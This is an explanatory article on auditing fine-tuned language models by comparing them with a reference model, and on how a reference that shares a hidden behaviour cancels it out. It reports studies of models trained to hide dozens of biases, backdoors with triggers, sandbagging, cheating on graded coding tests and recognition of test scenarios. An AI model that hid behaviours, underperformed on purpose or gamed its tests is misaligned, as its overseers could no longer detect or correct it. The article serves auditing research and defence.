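# Auditing fine-tuned language models when the reference model has the same hidden behavior

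## Auditing a model by comparing it with another

Auditing a language model means searching for behavior that its developers or users would not want, such as a concealed bias or a tendency to misbehave in response to a trigger. In many audits, the auditor runs the model under audit (the suspect model) alongside a second model that represents normal behavior (the reference model) and investigates the differences. Researchers call this model diffing. They use it mostly to find hidden behaviors, which are tendencies that ordinary testing does not reveal, often because they appear only in certain contexts. The method works best when the reference is clean, meaning that it does not have the behavior in question.

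An auditor may receive a finished model without knowing what is wrong with it or what triggers the problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model like this by training it to have 52 biases based on false claims about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate ruins the dish. They then trained the model to hide the biases. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared an openly available replica with the model it was trained from, using general text unrelated to the biases. At each point in the text, they listed the words whose scores the extra training had raised most, then counted how often each word was listed. "Kotlin", a programming language that figures in another of the biases, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The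 full list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases, although the procedure used no information about any of them.

This model is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known behavior so that they can test audit methods on it.

### What there is to compare

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine this computation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from prompt to prompt.

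Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions. The suspect's base model is the model that the developer fine-tuned to produce the suspect.

Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as a text passes through its layers, so they change with every prompt. Logits are the final raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, before the model converts them into probabilities. For each token, Kocher's team subtracted the base model's logit from the suspect's.

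### Why auditors compare at all

Choosing the tests is difficult when an auditor tests the suspect model on its own. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind points out that an evaluation "can only expose things that you are looking for". Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes the search for rare behaviors as a needle-in-a-haystack problem that often ends with users finding the behaviors after release.

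Auditors can fail to find a hidden behavior even when they know there is one. In an auditing game, researchers implant a behavior in a model, and a team tries to identify it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark built from such models, reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a game run by Marks and colleagues. A later game concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on certain tests. The auditors had to sort five models into sandbaggers and harmless decoys, and Kocher and colleagues report that they classified one of the five correctly.

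An auditor who compares two models does not have to guess the behavior in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken the comparison to version control in software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, argue that the changes made by fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and is more targeted.

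Measurements taken inside a model also have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 7 for "chocolate" is neither high nor low in itself. Activations are even harder to interpret on their own, since each is a long list of numbers with no units. A second model provides a baseline. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on random web text and translated the differences into words. They gave these to an AI agent that had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91 percent of 33 model organisms after asking the models at most five questions. Agents without the activation differences managed 39 percent with fifty questions.

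Both kinds of agent could question the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, so the gap between them shows what access to internal differences adds to comparing the models through conversation. The gap was also measured on narrowly trained models, which are unusually easy to interpret. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

Google DeepMind ran the more direct test, comparing an agent that had access to two models with a nearly identical agent that had access to one. The planted behaviors were subtle and appeared only when the prompt met some condition. Examples included answers about 10 percent longer than usual and Python code indented with the opposite number of spaces. The agent with two models almost always did better, although an agent with one model often noticed cruder behaviors, such as replying in French. In one trial, the odd indentation appeared only when the prompt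 mentioned an animal. The agent with two models reported the indentation but missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that dogs and cats in the suspect's stories were all named Barnaby. That may well have been true, but the researchers had made the suspect by lightly rewriting an ordinary model's answers, so the ordinary model almost certainly had the same habit, and it would not have shown up as a difference if the agent had had a reference.

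### Kinds of reference model

Auditors have used several kinds of model as the reference, and each carries its own assumption about where the hidden behavior came from.

| Reference | What it is | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model from which the developer fine-tuned the suspect | The behavior entered during fine-tuning |
| Earlier checkpoint | A copy of the model saved partway through training | The behavior appeared, or grew markedly, after that point |
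| Sibling model | Another model trained from the same base, but not an ancestor of the suspect | Neither the shared base nor the sibling's own training produced the behavior |
| Unrelated family | A model with a different design and its own pretraining | Two separate training histories did not lead to the same behavior |
| Purpose-built control | A model that the auditor trains for the comparison | The starting model is clean, and the training does not copy the behavior across |

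Auditors usually compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) states the assumption behind this choice, that the model was harmless before fine-tuning, and considers only what fine-tuning introduced. The assumption is reasonable in the paper's setting, where a company lets customers fine-tune a model it has already safety-trained.

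The audited model can have more than one ancestor. Many model organisms start from a chat model, which itself started from a model with only pretraining. Minder and colleagues tried both as the reference for five implanted sets of false facts and found no significant difference in how well their agent did. The choice would matter a great deal for behavior that the chat training introduced, since only the pretrained model predates it.

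Developers can choose a more exact starting point because they keep checkpoints. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that a pre-release audit found the model's internal recognition of test scenarios had grown more salient during training. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model family, published checkpoints from the later stages of training. Goodfire used these to trace a harmful behavior to one stage, direct preference optimization, in which a model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Outsiders without checkpoints can compare successive releases. Google DeepMind did this with its own models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the prompt mentioned self-harm.

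Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use sibling models in a supporting role in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained four suspects from the same Qwen model, each with a different trigger, and scored all of them on one fixed pool of prompts. A prompt about Harry Potter should stand out only for the suspect whose trigger involves Harry Potter, so each suspect serves as a check on the rest. This works because the experimenters know what they put into each model, whereas an auditor who takes a sibling from a public repository doesn't know what was put into it.

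Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two models from different families, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They found an internal feature in Qwen that governs alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The comparison shows where the models differ, but neither is a neutral standard, so the auditor has to decide which of them, if either, is behaving normally.

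Haselhorst and colleagues' main method is to build the reference model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, possibly from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand everyday prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the new model should learn how the suspect ordinarily works without learning the hidden behavior. A stricter built reference is the matched control, a model trained like the suspect in every respect except the hidden behavior. The suspect's developer can produce one, but an outside auditor usually cannot, because they do not know what to leave out.

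### Treatment, control and counterfactual

Other fields have long used references, and their vocabulary makes the assumptions easier to state. Suppose a city wants to know whether a training course (the treatment) helps unemployed people find jobs. A year later, 60 percent of those who took the course have work, but some would have found work anyway. The city needs to know the counterfactual, which is the share of these same people who would have had jobs without the course. Nobody can observe that, so the city looks at a control group of similar people who did not take the course. If 45 percent of the control group have jobs, the city estimates the effect of the course at 15 percentage points.

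For that estimate to be right, the control group has to resemble the trainees in everything else that affects finding a job, which statisticians call exchangeability. There must also be no interference, meaning that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. If trainees pass their course notes to friends in the control group, the friends do better than they otherwise would, and the course looks less effective than it is. Interference can also make the course look more effective than it is, as when trainees take vacancies that people in the control group would have filled.

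*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to the training of AI models. The treatment is a change to the training recipe, and its effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. In an audit, the treatment is the part of the fine-tuning that installed the hidden behavior. The outcome is whatever the auditor measures, such as a logit, an activation or how often a behavior occurs. The counterfactual is the suspect model as it would have been without that part of its training, and the reference model serves as the control group.

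The base model is the suspect model before fine-tuning, so an auditor can run both on the same prompts and compare their answers. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, and a difference between the two models may not be the hidden behavior. Google DeepMind used an agent to compare a model organism that secretly assumes its user is a woman with its base model. The agent reported shorter answers, plainer formatting and fewer reminders that the user was talking to an AI. The differences that were spot-checked seemed to be real, but the agent did not report the hidden assumption. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) attributes a similar failure to the assumption rarely showing on the 1,000 prompts used.

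Models with separate weights can interfere with each other only through some channel, such as one training on the other's outputs. The purpose-built reference model from Haselhorst and colleagues has such a channel by design, because it trains on the suspect's activations. Its value as a control depends on that training not also transferring the hidden behavior.

### When the reference may not be clean

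A reference model can also have the behavior from the start, without any interference. Dumas and colleagues write in a footnote that base models can probably show many of the troubling behaviors that people associate with fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often these behaviors occur and what triggers them.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning added can rightly leave out a behavior that the base model already had to the same degree. But a hospital about to install the model wants to know whether the model has the behavior, wherever it came from, and comparing it with the base model can mislead the hospital.

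The political feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen3-8B also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen3 model. They compared each with an American model, using Llama as the reference for Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for the DeepSeek model. If they had compared the two Chinese models with each other, the shared feature would have stood out far less, and perhaps not at all. Google DeepMind tested its agent on pairs of identical models, where the correct report is that nothing differs, and the agent raised few false alarms. It should also report no difference between two identical models that have the same backdoor.

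If an auditor finds no difference between the two models, the suspect model may not have the hidden behavior, the prompts may have failed to trigger it, or the reference model may have it too. The third possibility is the hardest to check by comparing the two models, because more prompts of the same kind may not reveal it.

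## Why a shared behavior cancels out

Suppose a chatbot recommends one bank in 20 percent of its answers to questions about savings, although no user asked about that bank. An auditor puts the same questions to a reference model, which also recommends the bank in 20 percent of its answers. The difference between the two rates is zero, just as it would be if neither model ever mentioned the bank.

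Let p_S be the rate of the behavior in the suspect model and p_R the rate in the reference model. A comparison measures the difference, D = p_S − p_R. Whether a shared behavior leads to a mistake depends on what the auditor wanted to learn from D.

### Three questions, one measurement

The hospital that wants to know whether a model has the behavior needs only p_S. The company that fine-tuned it may want to know whether the fine-tuning caused the behavior, which is measured by p_S − p_0, where p_0 is the rate the same model would have had without the fine-tuning. A customer choosing between two products may only care whether one is worse than the other, which D measures directly. Statisticians call each of these quantities an estimand, meaning the exact quantity that someone wants a comparison to measure. In its guidance on control groups, the US drug regulator, the FDA, similarly distinguishes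 finding out whether a drug works from finding out how it compares with another drug.

| Question | Quantity | When D gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the suspect have the behavior? | p_S | When the reference never shows it (p_R = 0) |
| Did the fine-tuning cause it? | p_S − p_0 | When the reference shows it as often as the suspect would have without the fine-tuning (p_R = p_0) |
| Is the suspect unusual? | p_S − p_R | Always, but only relative to the chosen reference |

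The suspect without its fine-tuning is the base model, so when the base model is the reference, p_R equals p_0 and D equals p_S − p_0, whatever the value of p_0. If the base model and the suspect both recommend the bank 20 percent of the time, the fine-tuning added nothing to that rate, and zero is the correct difference. It would be a mistake to conclude that the suspect is clean, because it still recommends the bank 20 percent of the time. An estimate of D from a limited number of prompts will vary around the true value, but it is unbiased, meaning it does not tend to be too high or too low.

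A sibling model is a riskier reference, because it has had training of its own. The difference then splits into two parts:

D = (p_S − p_0) − (p_R − p_0)

The first bracket is the effect of the suspect's fine-tuning. The second is the effect of the sibling's own training, which biases the estimate of what the suspect's fine-tuning caused. Suppose the base model recommends the bank 2 percent of the time, the suspect 20 percent, and a sibling trained on some of the same tainted data 15 percent. The suspect's fine-tuning added 18 points, but comparing it with the sibling shows a difference of only 5, because the sibling's training added 13.

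The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If the base model and the suspect both recommend the bank 20 percent of the time, but the sibling's developer trained the habit out, comparing the suspect with the sibling shows a large difference. The auditor then correctly finds the behavior in the suspect but wrongly attributes it to the suspect's fine-tuning. A clean reference is best for finding a behavior, but it can be a poor choice for explaining where the behavior came from.

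"Without the fine-tuning" can also mean either without any of it or without only the suspicious part. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, one with correct answers and one with subtly harmful ones. The original model complied with 13 percent of clearly harmful requests, the version trained on correct advice with 21 percent, and the version trained on harmful advice with 38 percent. The whole fine-tuning on harmful advice therefore added 25 percentage points, of which the harmful content accounted for about 16.

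With only 35 requests in the test, the rise from 13 to 21 percent could be due to chance. But when Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the version trained on correct advice had a refusal rate 31 percentage points lower than the original's. That comparison was exploratory, though it agrees with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. This is why Kaplan measured the effect of harmful advice against the correct-advice version rather than the original.

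### Full sharing, partial sharing and a worse reference

When the reference has the behavior at the same rate as the suspect, an auditor checking whether the suspect has it gets a false negative. Careful statistics do not prevent this. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model has changed since it was certified. A scoring program rates the certified model's and the current model's answers to each prompt, and a small neural network tries to tell the two sets of scores apart. The test tracks a value that starts at 1, rises when the network succeeds and falls when it fails. It raises an alarm if the value reaches 20. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

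The test performed well on models whose safety training Richter and colleagues had deliberately removed. For Llama 3, it detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. But if both models have the same backdoor at the same rate, their scores have the same distribution, so the limit on false alarms ensures that the backdoored model passes at least 95 percent of the time. This result is correct, because nothing changed after certification. Any error was made during certification, which the test assumes was sound.

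Drug trials meant to show that a new drug is as good as an established one have the same weakness. As the FDA notes in its guidance, the two drugs would also look alike if neither had worked. Only a trial that finds a difference shows by its own result that it could detect one. The FDA therefore asks for evidence from earlier trials that the established drug reliably beats a placebo. The equivalent for an audit would be separate evidence that the reference model lacks the behavior.

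If the reference has the behavior at a lower rate than the suspect, the difference between them is smaller but not zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Let k be the reference's rate as a fraction of the suspect's rate, p_S. The difference is then D = (1 − k) p_S. If k is 0.75 and the suspect recommends the bank 20 percent of the time, the difference is 5 percentage points, and an auditor who assumes the reference is clean will think the behavior is a quarter as common as it is. Econometricians sometimes correct for partly treated control groups by dividing the difference by 1 − k, but an auditor would have to know k to do the same.

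Attenuation can hide a large effect almost completely. Vazquez-Bare (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*, reanalyzed a program in Bogotá that randomly chose children to be eligible for cash payments conditional on school attendance. In households with three registered children, eligibility raised a child's attendance by about 16 percentage points if no sibling was eligible. Ineligible children also attended about 14 points more if a sibling was eligible. The plain difference between eligible and ineligible children was 0.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an analyst who looked only at that difference would have concluded that the program did nothing. The difference shrank partly because eligible children gained somewhat less when a sibling was eligible too.

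The reference can also have more of the behavior than the suspect. If the reference recommends the bank 20 percent of the time and the suspect 5 percent, D is −15 points. An auditor who assumes the reference is normal might report that someone had trained the suspect to avoid mentioning the bank. Many methods drop the minus sign. The distance that Richter and colleagues use is the same in both directions, so an auditor cannot tell from an alarm which model has more of the behavior.

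Software testers encountered both kinds of error earlier, when they ran several neural networks on the same input and treated disagreement as a sign of a fault. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that this method missed some inputs that all the networks got wrong and flagged others that a network had handled correctly.

### Adding the same amount to every model

A short proof shows how general the cancellation is. Suppose an auditor has any number of models and records a score for each of them on each prompt. Write y_i(x) for the score of model i on prompt x. It could be the probability of misbehaving, a logit, or one of the numbers in an activation. Now give every model a further behavior that raises its score on prompt x by the same amount, b(x). This amount can be zero on ordinary prompts and large on the few that contain a trigger. For any two models i and j,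 the new difference is

[y_i(x) + b(x)] − [y_j(x) + b(x)] = y_i(x) − y_j(x)

The differences between the models' scores are the same whether or not the models share the added behavior. Any statistic computed only from these differences is therefore also unchanged, including averages, maximums, rankings of prompts, and the output of any AI system that receives only the differences. Using more prompts does not help, nor does adding models that share the behavior.

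Conversely, any statistic that stays the same when every model's score on a prompt shifts by the same amount depends only on differences between the models. This is because subtracting model 1's score from every score on each prompt leaves the statistic unchanged, and its only inputs are then differences from model 1. So an auditor who wants to detect a behavior that all the models share needs at least one measurement that is not a difference between them, such as the suspect's own rate.

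Some methods keep such information. Jiralerspong and Bricken sort the internal features of two models into three sets, one exclusive to each model and one that both share. A shared behavior would most likely end up in the shared set, where an auditor who searches only the exclusive sets would miss it.

The same cancellation makes comparisons useful. Kaplan used another AI model as a judge to label the answers, and it can make mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels an extra 3 percent of each model's answers as harmful, that error disappears from the difference. Kaplan argues that the judge therefore does not need to be more capable than the models it judges. As a check, Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice. On questions about self-interest, the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average. Subtraction removes a shared behavior in the same way as a judge's error, so D cannot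 show which of the two was removed.

Subtraction does not remove every error. A judge that misses a fixed proportion of cases shrinks every difference by that proportion. In a check on medical advice, Kaplan's judge recognized only 77 percent of answers known to be harmful, so a true difference of 40 points would be measured as about 31.

The proof also requires the shared behavior to add the same amount on each prompt, but two models can have equal rates while misbehaving on different prompts. If each recommends the bank at random in 20 percent of its answers, they will disagree on about 32 percent of the prompts. An auditor who reads those answers will soon notice the recommendations, even though D is zero. A backdoor that both models inherited from the same base is much harder to notice this way, because the same prompts tend to trigger it in both.

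### How many prompts a contaminated reference costs

A partly contaminated reference leaves a difference to find, but the auditor needs more prompts to find it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. For yes-or-no outcomes, with a separate set of prompts for each model, it becomes

n = 7.85 × [p_S(1 − p_S) + p_R(1 − p_R)] / D²

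Here n is the number of prompts per model, and the term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two models' answers. The factor 7.85 assumes the common choices of 80 percent power, meaning the test detects a real difference 80 percent of the time, and a 5 percent false alarm rate when no difference exists, counting errors in both directions. Because the formula divides by the square of D, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

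For a suspect with a rate of 20 percent and a reference with 5 percent, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.2075, and D² is 0.0225. The answer is 73 prompts per model. The cost climbs steeply as the reference approaches the suspect:

| Rate in suspect | Rate in reference | Difference | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 73 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | about 900 |
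| 20% | 19% | 1 point | about 25,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | No number suffices |

When the rates are equal, the test still raises an alarm 5 percent of the time by chance, and using more prompts does not change that. An audit planned for a clean reference can fail even when the reference's rate is well below the fine-tuned model's. For example, 100 prompts per model is more than enough if the reference shows the behavior 5 percent of the time, but far too few if it does so 15 percent of the time.

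The behavior is not hard to see in any of these cases. An auditor who knew to look for the bank would have a better than 80 percent chance of seeing it within eight of the suspect's answers. The comparison takes more answers because the auditor relies on the difference between the models to learn what to look for.

Hidden behaviors often appear in far fewer than 20 percent of replies, and at lower rates contamination adds more to the number of replies an audit needs. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.9 percent from one of 0.4 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, telling 0.9 percent from zero takes fewer than 900. Prompts that rephrase one another provide less information, because a model tends to answer them alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

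Auditors can recover some of the lost statistical power by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt. Miller recommends this wherever possible because two models usually find the same questions easy or hard, and that shared variation cancels when their scores are subtracted. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test on which models score about 50 percent. To reach statistical significance, two models' scores must differ by 11 points if the analyst treats them as unrelated, 8 points if the analyst pairs the answers, and 2 to 4 points if the analyst also averages several answers to each question.

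Pairing can help even more when the reference is partly contaminated. Suppose the reference recommends the bank on 15 percent of prompts, and the suspect recommends it on those same prompts plus another 5 percent. The models then disagree only on that 5 percent, where the suspect is always the one recommending the bank, so about 150 prompts are enough to detect the difference instead of 900. Pairing doesn't help when the rates are equal, because there is no average difference to detect.

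A precise finding of "no difference" has the same limit. Kaplan reports such findings as the largest difference the data still allow. On one measure, a model whose training data were three-quarters harmful came within 3 points of the correct-advice version. That result bounds the difference, D, but the auditor can bound the suspect's own rate only if they also know the reference's rate, or at least an interval for it.

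### What a reference should share

Comparing two models reveals only their differences, so a reference model should share everything the auditor wants to ignore and lack the behavior the auditor wants to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) comes close to this by pairing model organisms with matched controls.

The topic and style of the reference model's training matter because ordinary fine-tuning also leaves large traces. Kaplan tracked an internal measurement associated with power-seeking. Training on correct medical advice did not make the model's behavior more self-interested, but it moved the measurement about twice as far as later training on harmful content did. If the original model had been the reference, about two-thirds of the change would have come from harmless training. The two models' training data rarely match perfectly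 in topic and style. In a second experiment, on financial advice, the risky answers came from one source and a different AI model wrote the prudent ones, so some of the difference may come from style.

Prompt format can matter just as much. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical questions with two independently written sets of software, then compared the results to find faults. A mismatch in text formatting changed the model's prediction error about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults they also found. If an auditor formats prompts differently for the suspect and the reference, a difference of this kind could mask a hidden behavior. The server can matter too, since Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

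Tran and Dang's work also shows the danger of comparing versions that share too much. They ran one of their two sets of numerical code from six programming languages, but count the six versions as a single test of the arithmetic because an arithmetic fault would appear in all of them. Yet four faults came to light only when they used a language that manages memory differently from the first two versions. Similarly, sibling models from one base can help reveal what each developer added, but they amount to one test of the base model, so adding more siblings does little if the behavior came from the base.

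### Hard cases

Chat models commonly refuse dangerous requests, so this behavior largely cancels when an auditor compares two of them, which is useful when searching for a backdoor. However, Haselhorst and colleagues note that two models with separate instruction training handle refusals differently, so some discrepancy on harmful prompts is normal even if neither has a backdoor. They argue that the discrepancy in their poisoned models was too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they had no formal procedure for distinguishing a backdoor's effect from that variation.

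Now suppose the auditor works for a poison-control center and wants to know whether the model is over-cautious and refuses legitimate questions about toxic doses. A reference that also refuses them is contaminated for this audit, even though the same reference was suitable for the backdoor search. Whether a reference is clean depends on which behavior the auditor is looking for, so nobody can certify a reference as clean in general.

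Kaplan's correct-advice models are harder to classify because whether a shared behavior should cancel out depends on the purpose of the comparison. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points. A researcher isolating the effect of harmful advice wants that drop to cancel out, so a matched control trained on correct advice is suitable. A clinic that plans to use a model trained on correct advice should worry about the drop, and comparing the model with another trained in the same way would probably not reveal it. The clinic should measure the refusal rate directly, or compare the model with the original to see what the training changed.

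In other cases, the same training teaches the model both the topic and the behavior. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspects had learned to cheat on coding tests, and its later training was almost entirely about graded tasks. They acknowledge that its unusual activations on prompts about grading could reflect that training in general rather than a disposition to cheat. A reference trained on the same tasks would remove the effect of the topic, but if the tasks reward cheating, it might learn to cheat as well. The developer could train the reference on the same tasks but fix the grading so that it no longer rewards cheating. An outside auditor has to choose between a reference that differs from the suspect in too many ways and one that may also cheat.

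## What each comparison method can and cannot see

Auditors can subtract scores, logits, activations or weights, and a contaminated reference causes different problems in each case. The table lists the main methods, using S for the suspect model and R for the reference.

| Method | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral shift test | Scores for each model's answers | Answers |
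| Written hypotheses | Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Answers |
| Diff Mining | Logits on ordinary text, ℓ_S − ℓ_R | Logits |
| Logit-difference amplification | The same difference, added back while the suspect writes | Logits |
| Activation Difference Lens | Average activations on ordinary text, h_S − h_R | Activations |
| Crosscoders | Features that one or both models use | Activations |
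| Rank-one truncation | Weights, W_S − W_R | Weights |

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models with planted behaviors, using the base model as the reference. The methods' formulas indicate what would change if the base model had the same behavior.

### Outputs

The behavioral shift test from Richter and colleagues keeps a running total that rises when a small neural network can tell the two models' scores apart. For each prompt, let b be the score of the certified model's answer and b′ the score of the current model's answer, both between 0 and 1. The network, φ, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½, and the test multiplies the total by

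(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where ε is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The network then trains on all the scores so far, to make the total grow as fast as it can on the next prompts. If both models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, whatever the network has learned. The multiplier then averages 1 when the tolerance is zero and less than 1 when it is higher, so the total has no tendency to grow.

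The tolerance exists because harmless changes can also shift a model's scores. Richter's group fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and toxicity rose each time. The test flagged all five models in every run at the lowest tolerances. The largest tolerance they tried was 0.076, the distance they measured between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less.

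A tolerance makes partial contamination more serious. For a yes-or-no behavior, the distance that the test compares with the tolerance ε cannot exceed the difference between the two models' rates. If the suspect recommends a bank in 20 percent of its answers and the reference does so in 15 percent, the distance is at most 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.076, the suspect passes at least 95 percent of the time, no matter how many prompts the auditor uses. With a clean reference, the distance could be as high as 0.20.

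The auditor can avoid this mistake by also checking the suspect's own average score, since the test already scores its answers. But this check works only for behavior the auditor thought to score. Richter and colleagues note that measuring deception or sandbagging is still an open problem, and that their test is not designed to find backdoors that general prompts rarely trigger.

An auditor who doesn't know what to score can ask a language model to look for differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests a method with four steps:

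1. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers.
2. Software groups similar differences into clusters.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The hypothesis is attributed to whichever model accounts for most of the differences in the cluster. If neither model accounts for at least 65 percent, the software discards the cluster.

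A judge model then reads both models' answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, it picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It is not told which model the hypothesis is about. The frequency, f, is the share of pairs where the judge picks an answer. The accuracy, a, is the share of those picks that match the hypothesis. The net difference between the models is f(2a − 1).

This worked well on a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, with the original Qwen as the reference. One hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent. Another was that its answers are much shorter, and the average length had in fact fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

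If both models have a behavior equally often, the accuracy is about 50 percent and the net difference is zero. But because of the 65 percent rule, the method would miss the behavior well before the rates are equal. Suppose the suspect recommends the bank in 20 percent of its answers, and the two models recommend it independently of each other on each prompt. Once the reference's rate reaches about 12 percent, the suspect accounts for less than 65 percent of the cases where only one model recommends the bank. The software then discards the cluster, even though the suspect recommends the bank over one and a half times as often as the reference.

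The researchers also investigated why the method missed the Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user is a woman. They confirmed that the model makes this assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. They used another model to select the 57 of the original 1,000 prompts most likely to reveal it, and collected 200 answers to each from both models. Both models assumed a female user in less than 7 percent of their answers. The base model's rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger set of 513 prompts gave similar results.

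On these prompts, the base model appeared to assume a female user about as often as the model trained to do so. Judging error may account for some of the base model's rate. For example, two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge counted only one as assuming a female user. Whether the base model's rate was real or came from the judge, there was almost no difference between the models to detect. The researchers suggest that prompts chosen to bring out the assumption might still reveal it.

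The paper also tests a method that feeds both models' answers to a third model and looks for internal features that are active more often on one set of answers than the other. It missed the gender assumption too. Because it selects the features with the largest differences in frequency, it is just as likely to miss a behavior that both models share.

### Logits

Diff Mining, the method that turned up "Kotlin" and "chocolate" in the model with 52 hidden biases, calculates a difference for every token v in the vocabulary:

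Δ(v) = ℓ_S(v) − ℓ_R(v)

Kocher and colleagues recommend doing this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts and counting how often each token is among the 100 with the largest Δ. In the model with 52 biases, "Kotlin" was in the top 100 at 15 percent of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5 percent.

Diff Mining also found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens in models trained on false facts about baking. This held for every training mixture, including those with up to twice as much ordinary text as false material. An AI agent given Diff Mining's tokens was better at working out what the training had been for.

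If the base model favors "chocolate" as strongly as the suspect does, Δ is zero and the token drops out of the ranking. The method still selects 100 tokens at each position, filling the gap with tokens that reflect other effects of the fine-tuning, so the auditor cannot tell from the list that anything is missing.

The effect of partial sharing is harder to predict because only the order of the tokens matters. A contaminated reference that halved every difference would leave the ranking unchanged, but one that halved only the difference for "chocolate" could move that token down the ranking. Vocabularies often contain 100,000 tokens or more, so a token has to rank in roughly the top tenth of a percent to be selected, and a small reduction could exclude it.

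An auditor who finds nothing might try different text, which can help when the reference is clean. For example, multilingual text revealed the model's bias toward color words in Spanish answers, and a set of math problems revealed its preference for giving probabilities as odds. But changing the text doesn't help if both models respond to it in the same way.

The ranking can also reflect something unusual about the reference. When the fine-tuning data included ordinary web text, Diff Mining often found that pornographic words had become more likely. Kocher's group suggest that earlier training may have suppressed these words in the base model, and that the web text partly reversed the suppression. If so, the ranking would reflect a restriction in the reference as much as a new behavior in the suspect.

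Diff Mining selects only the largest increases, so it never lists a token that scores higher under the reference than under the suspect. The auditor can find those tokens by swapping the two models and running the method again. This would be worth doing whenever the reference might be contaminated, since it could reveal a reference with more of the behavior than the suspect, though not one with the same amount.

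Logit-difference amplification, which Goodfire uses to search for rare behaviors, applies the same difference to change what the suspect writes. The auditor samples each new token from the amplified logits

ℓ_S + α(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

where α controls the strength. The aim is to make a behavior that normally appears once in thousands of answers appear often enough for someone to notice it.

Suppose the suspect's training raised the logit for a bank's name by 3, which makes the name about 20 times as likely relative to other tokens. With a clean reference and α = 1, amplification doubles the increase to 6, which makes the name about 400 times as likely. The table shows what happens if the reference's logit for the name is also higher.

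| Increase in the reference | Increase in the suspect after amplification | How many times as likely the name becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 403 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

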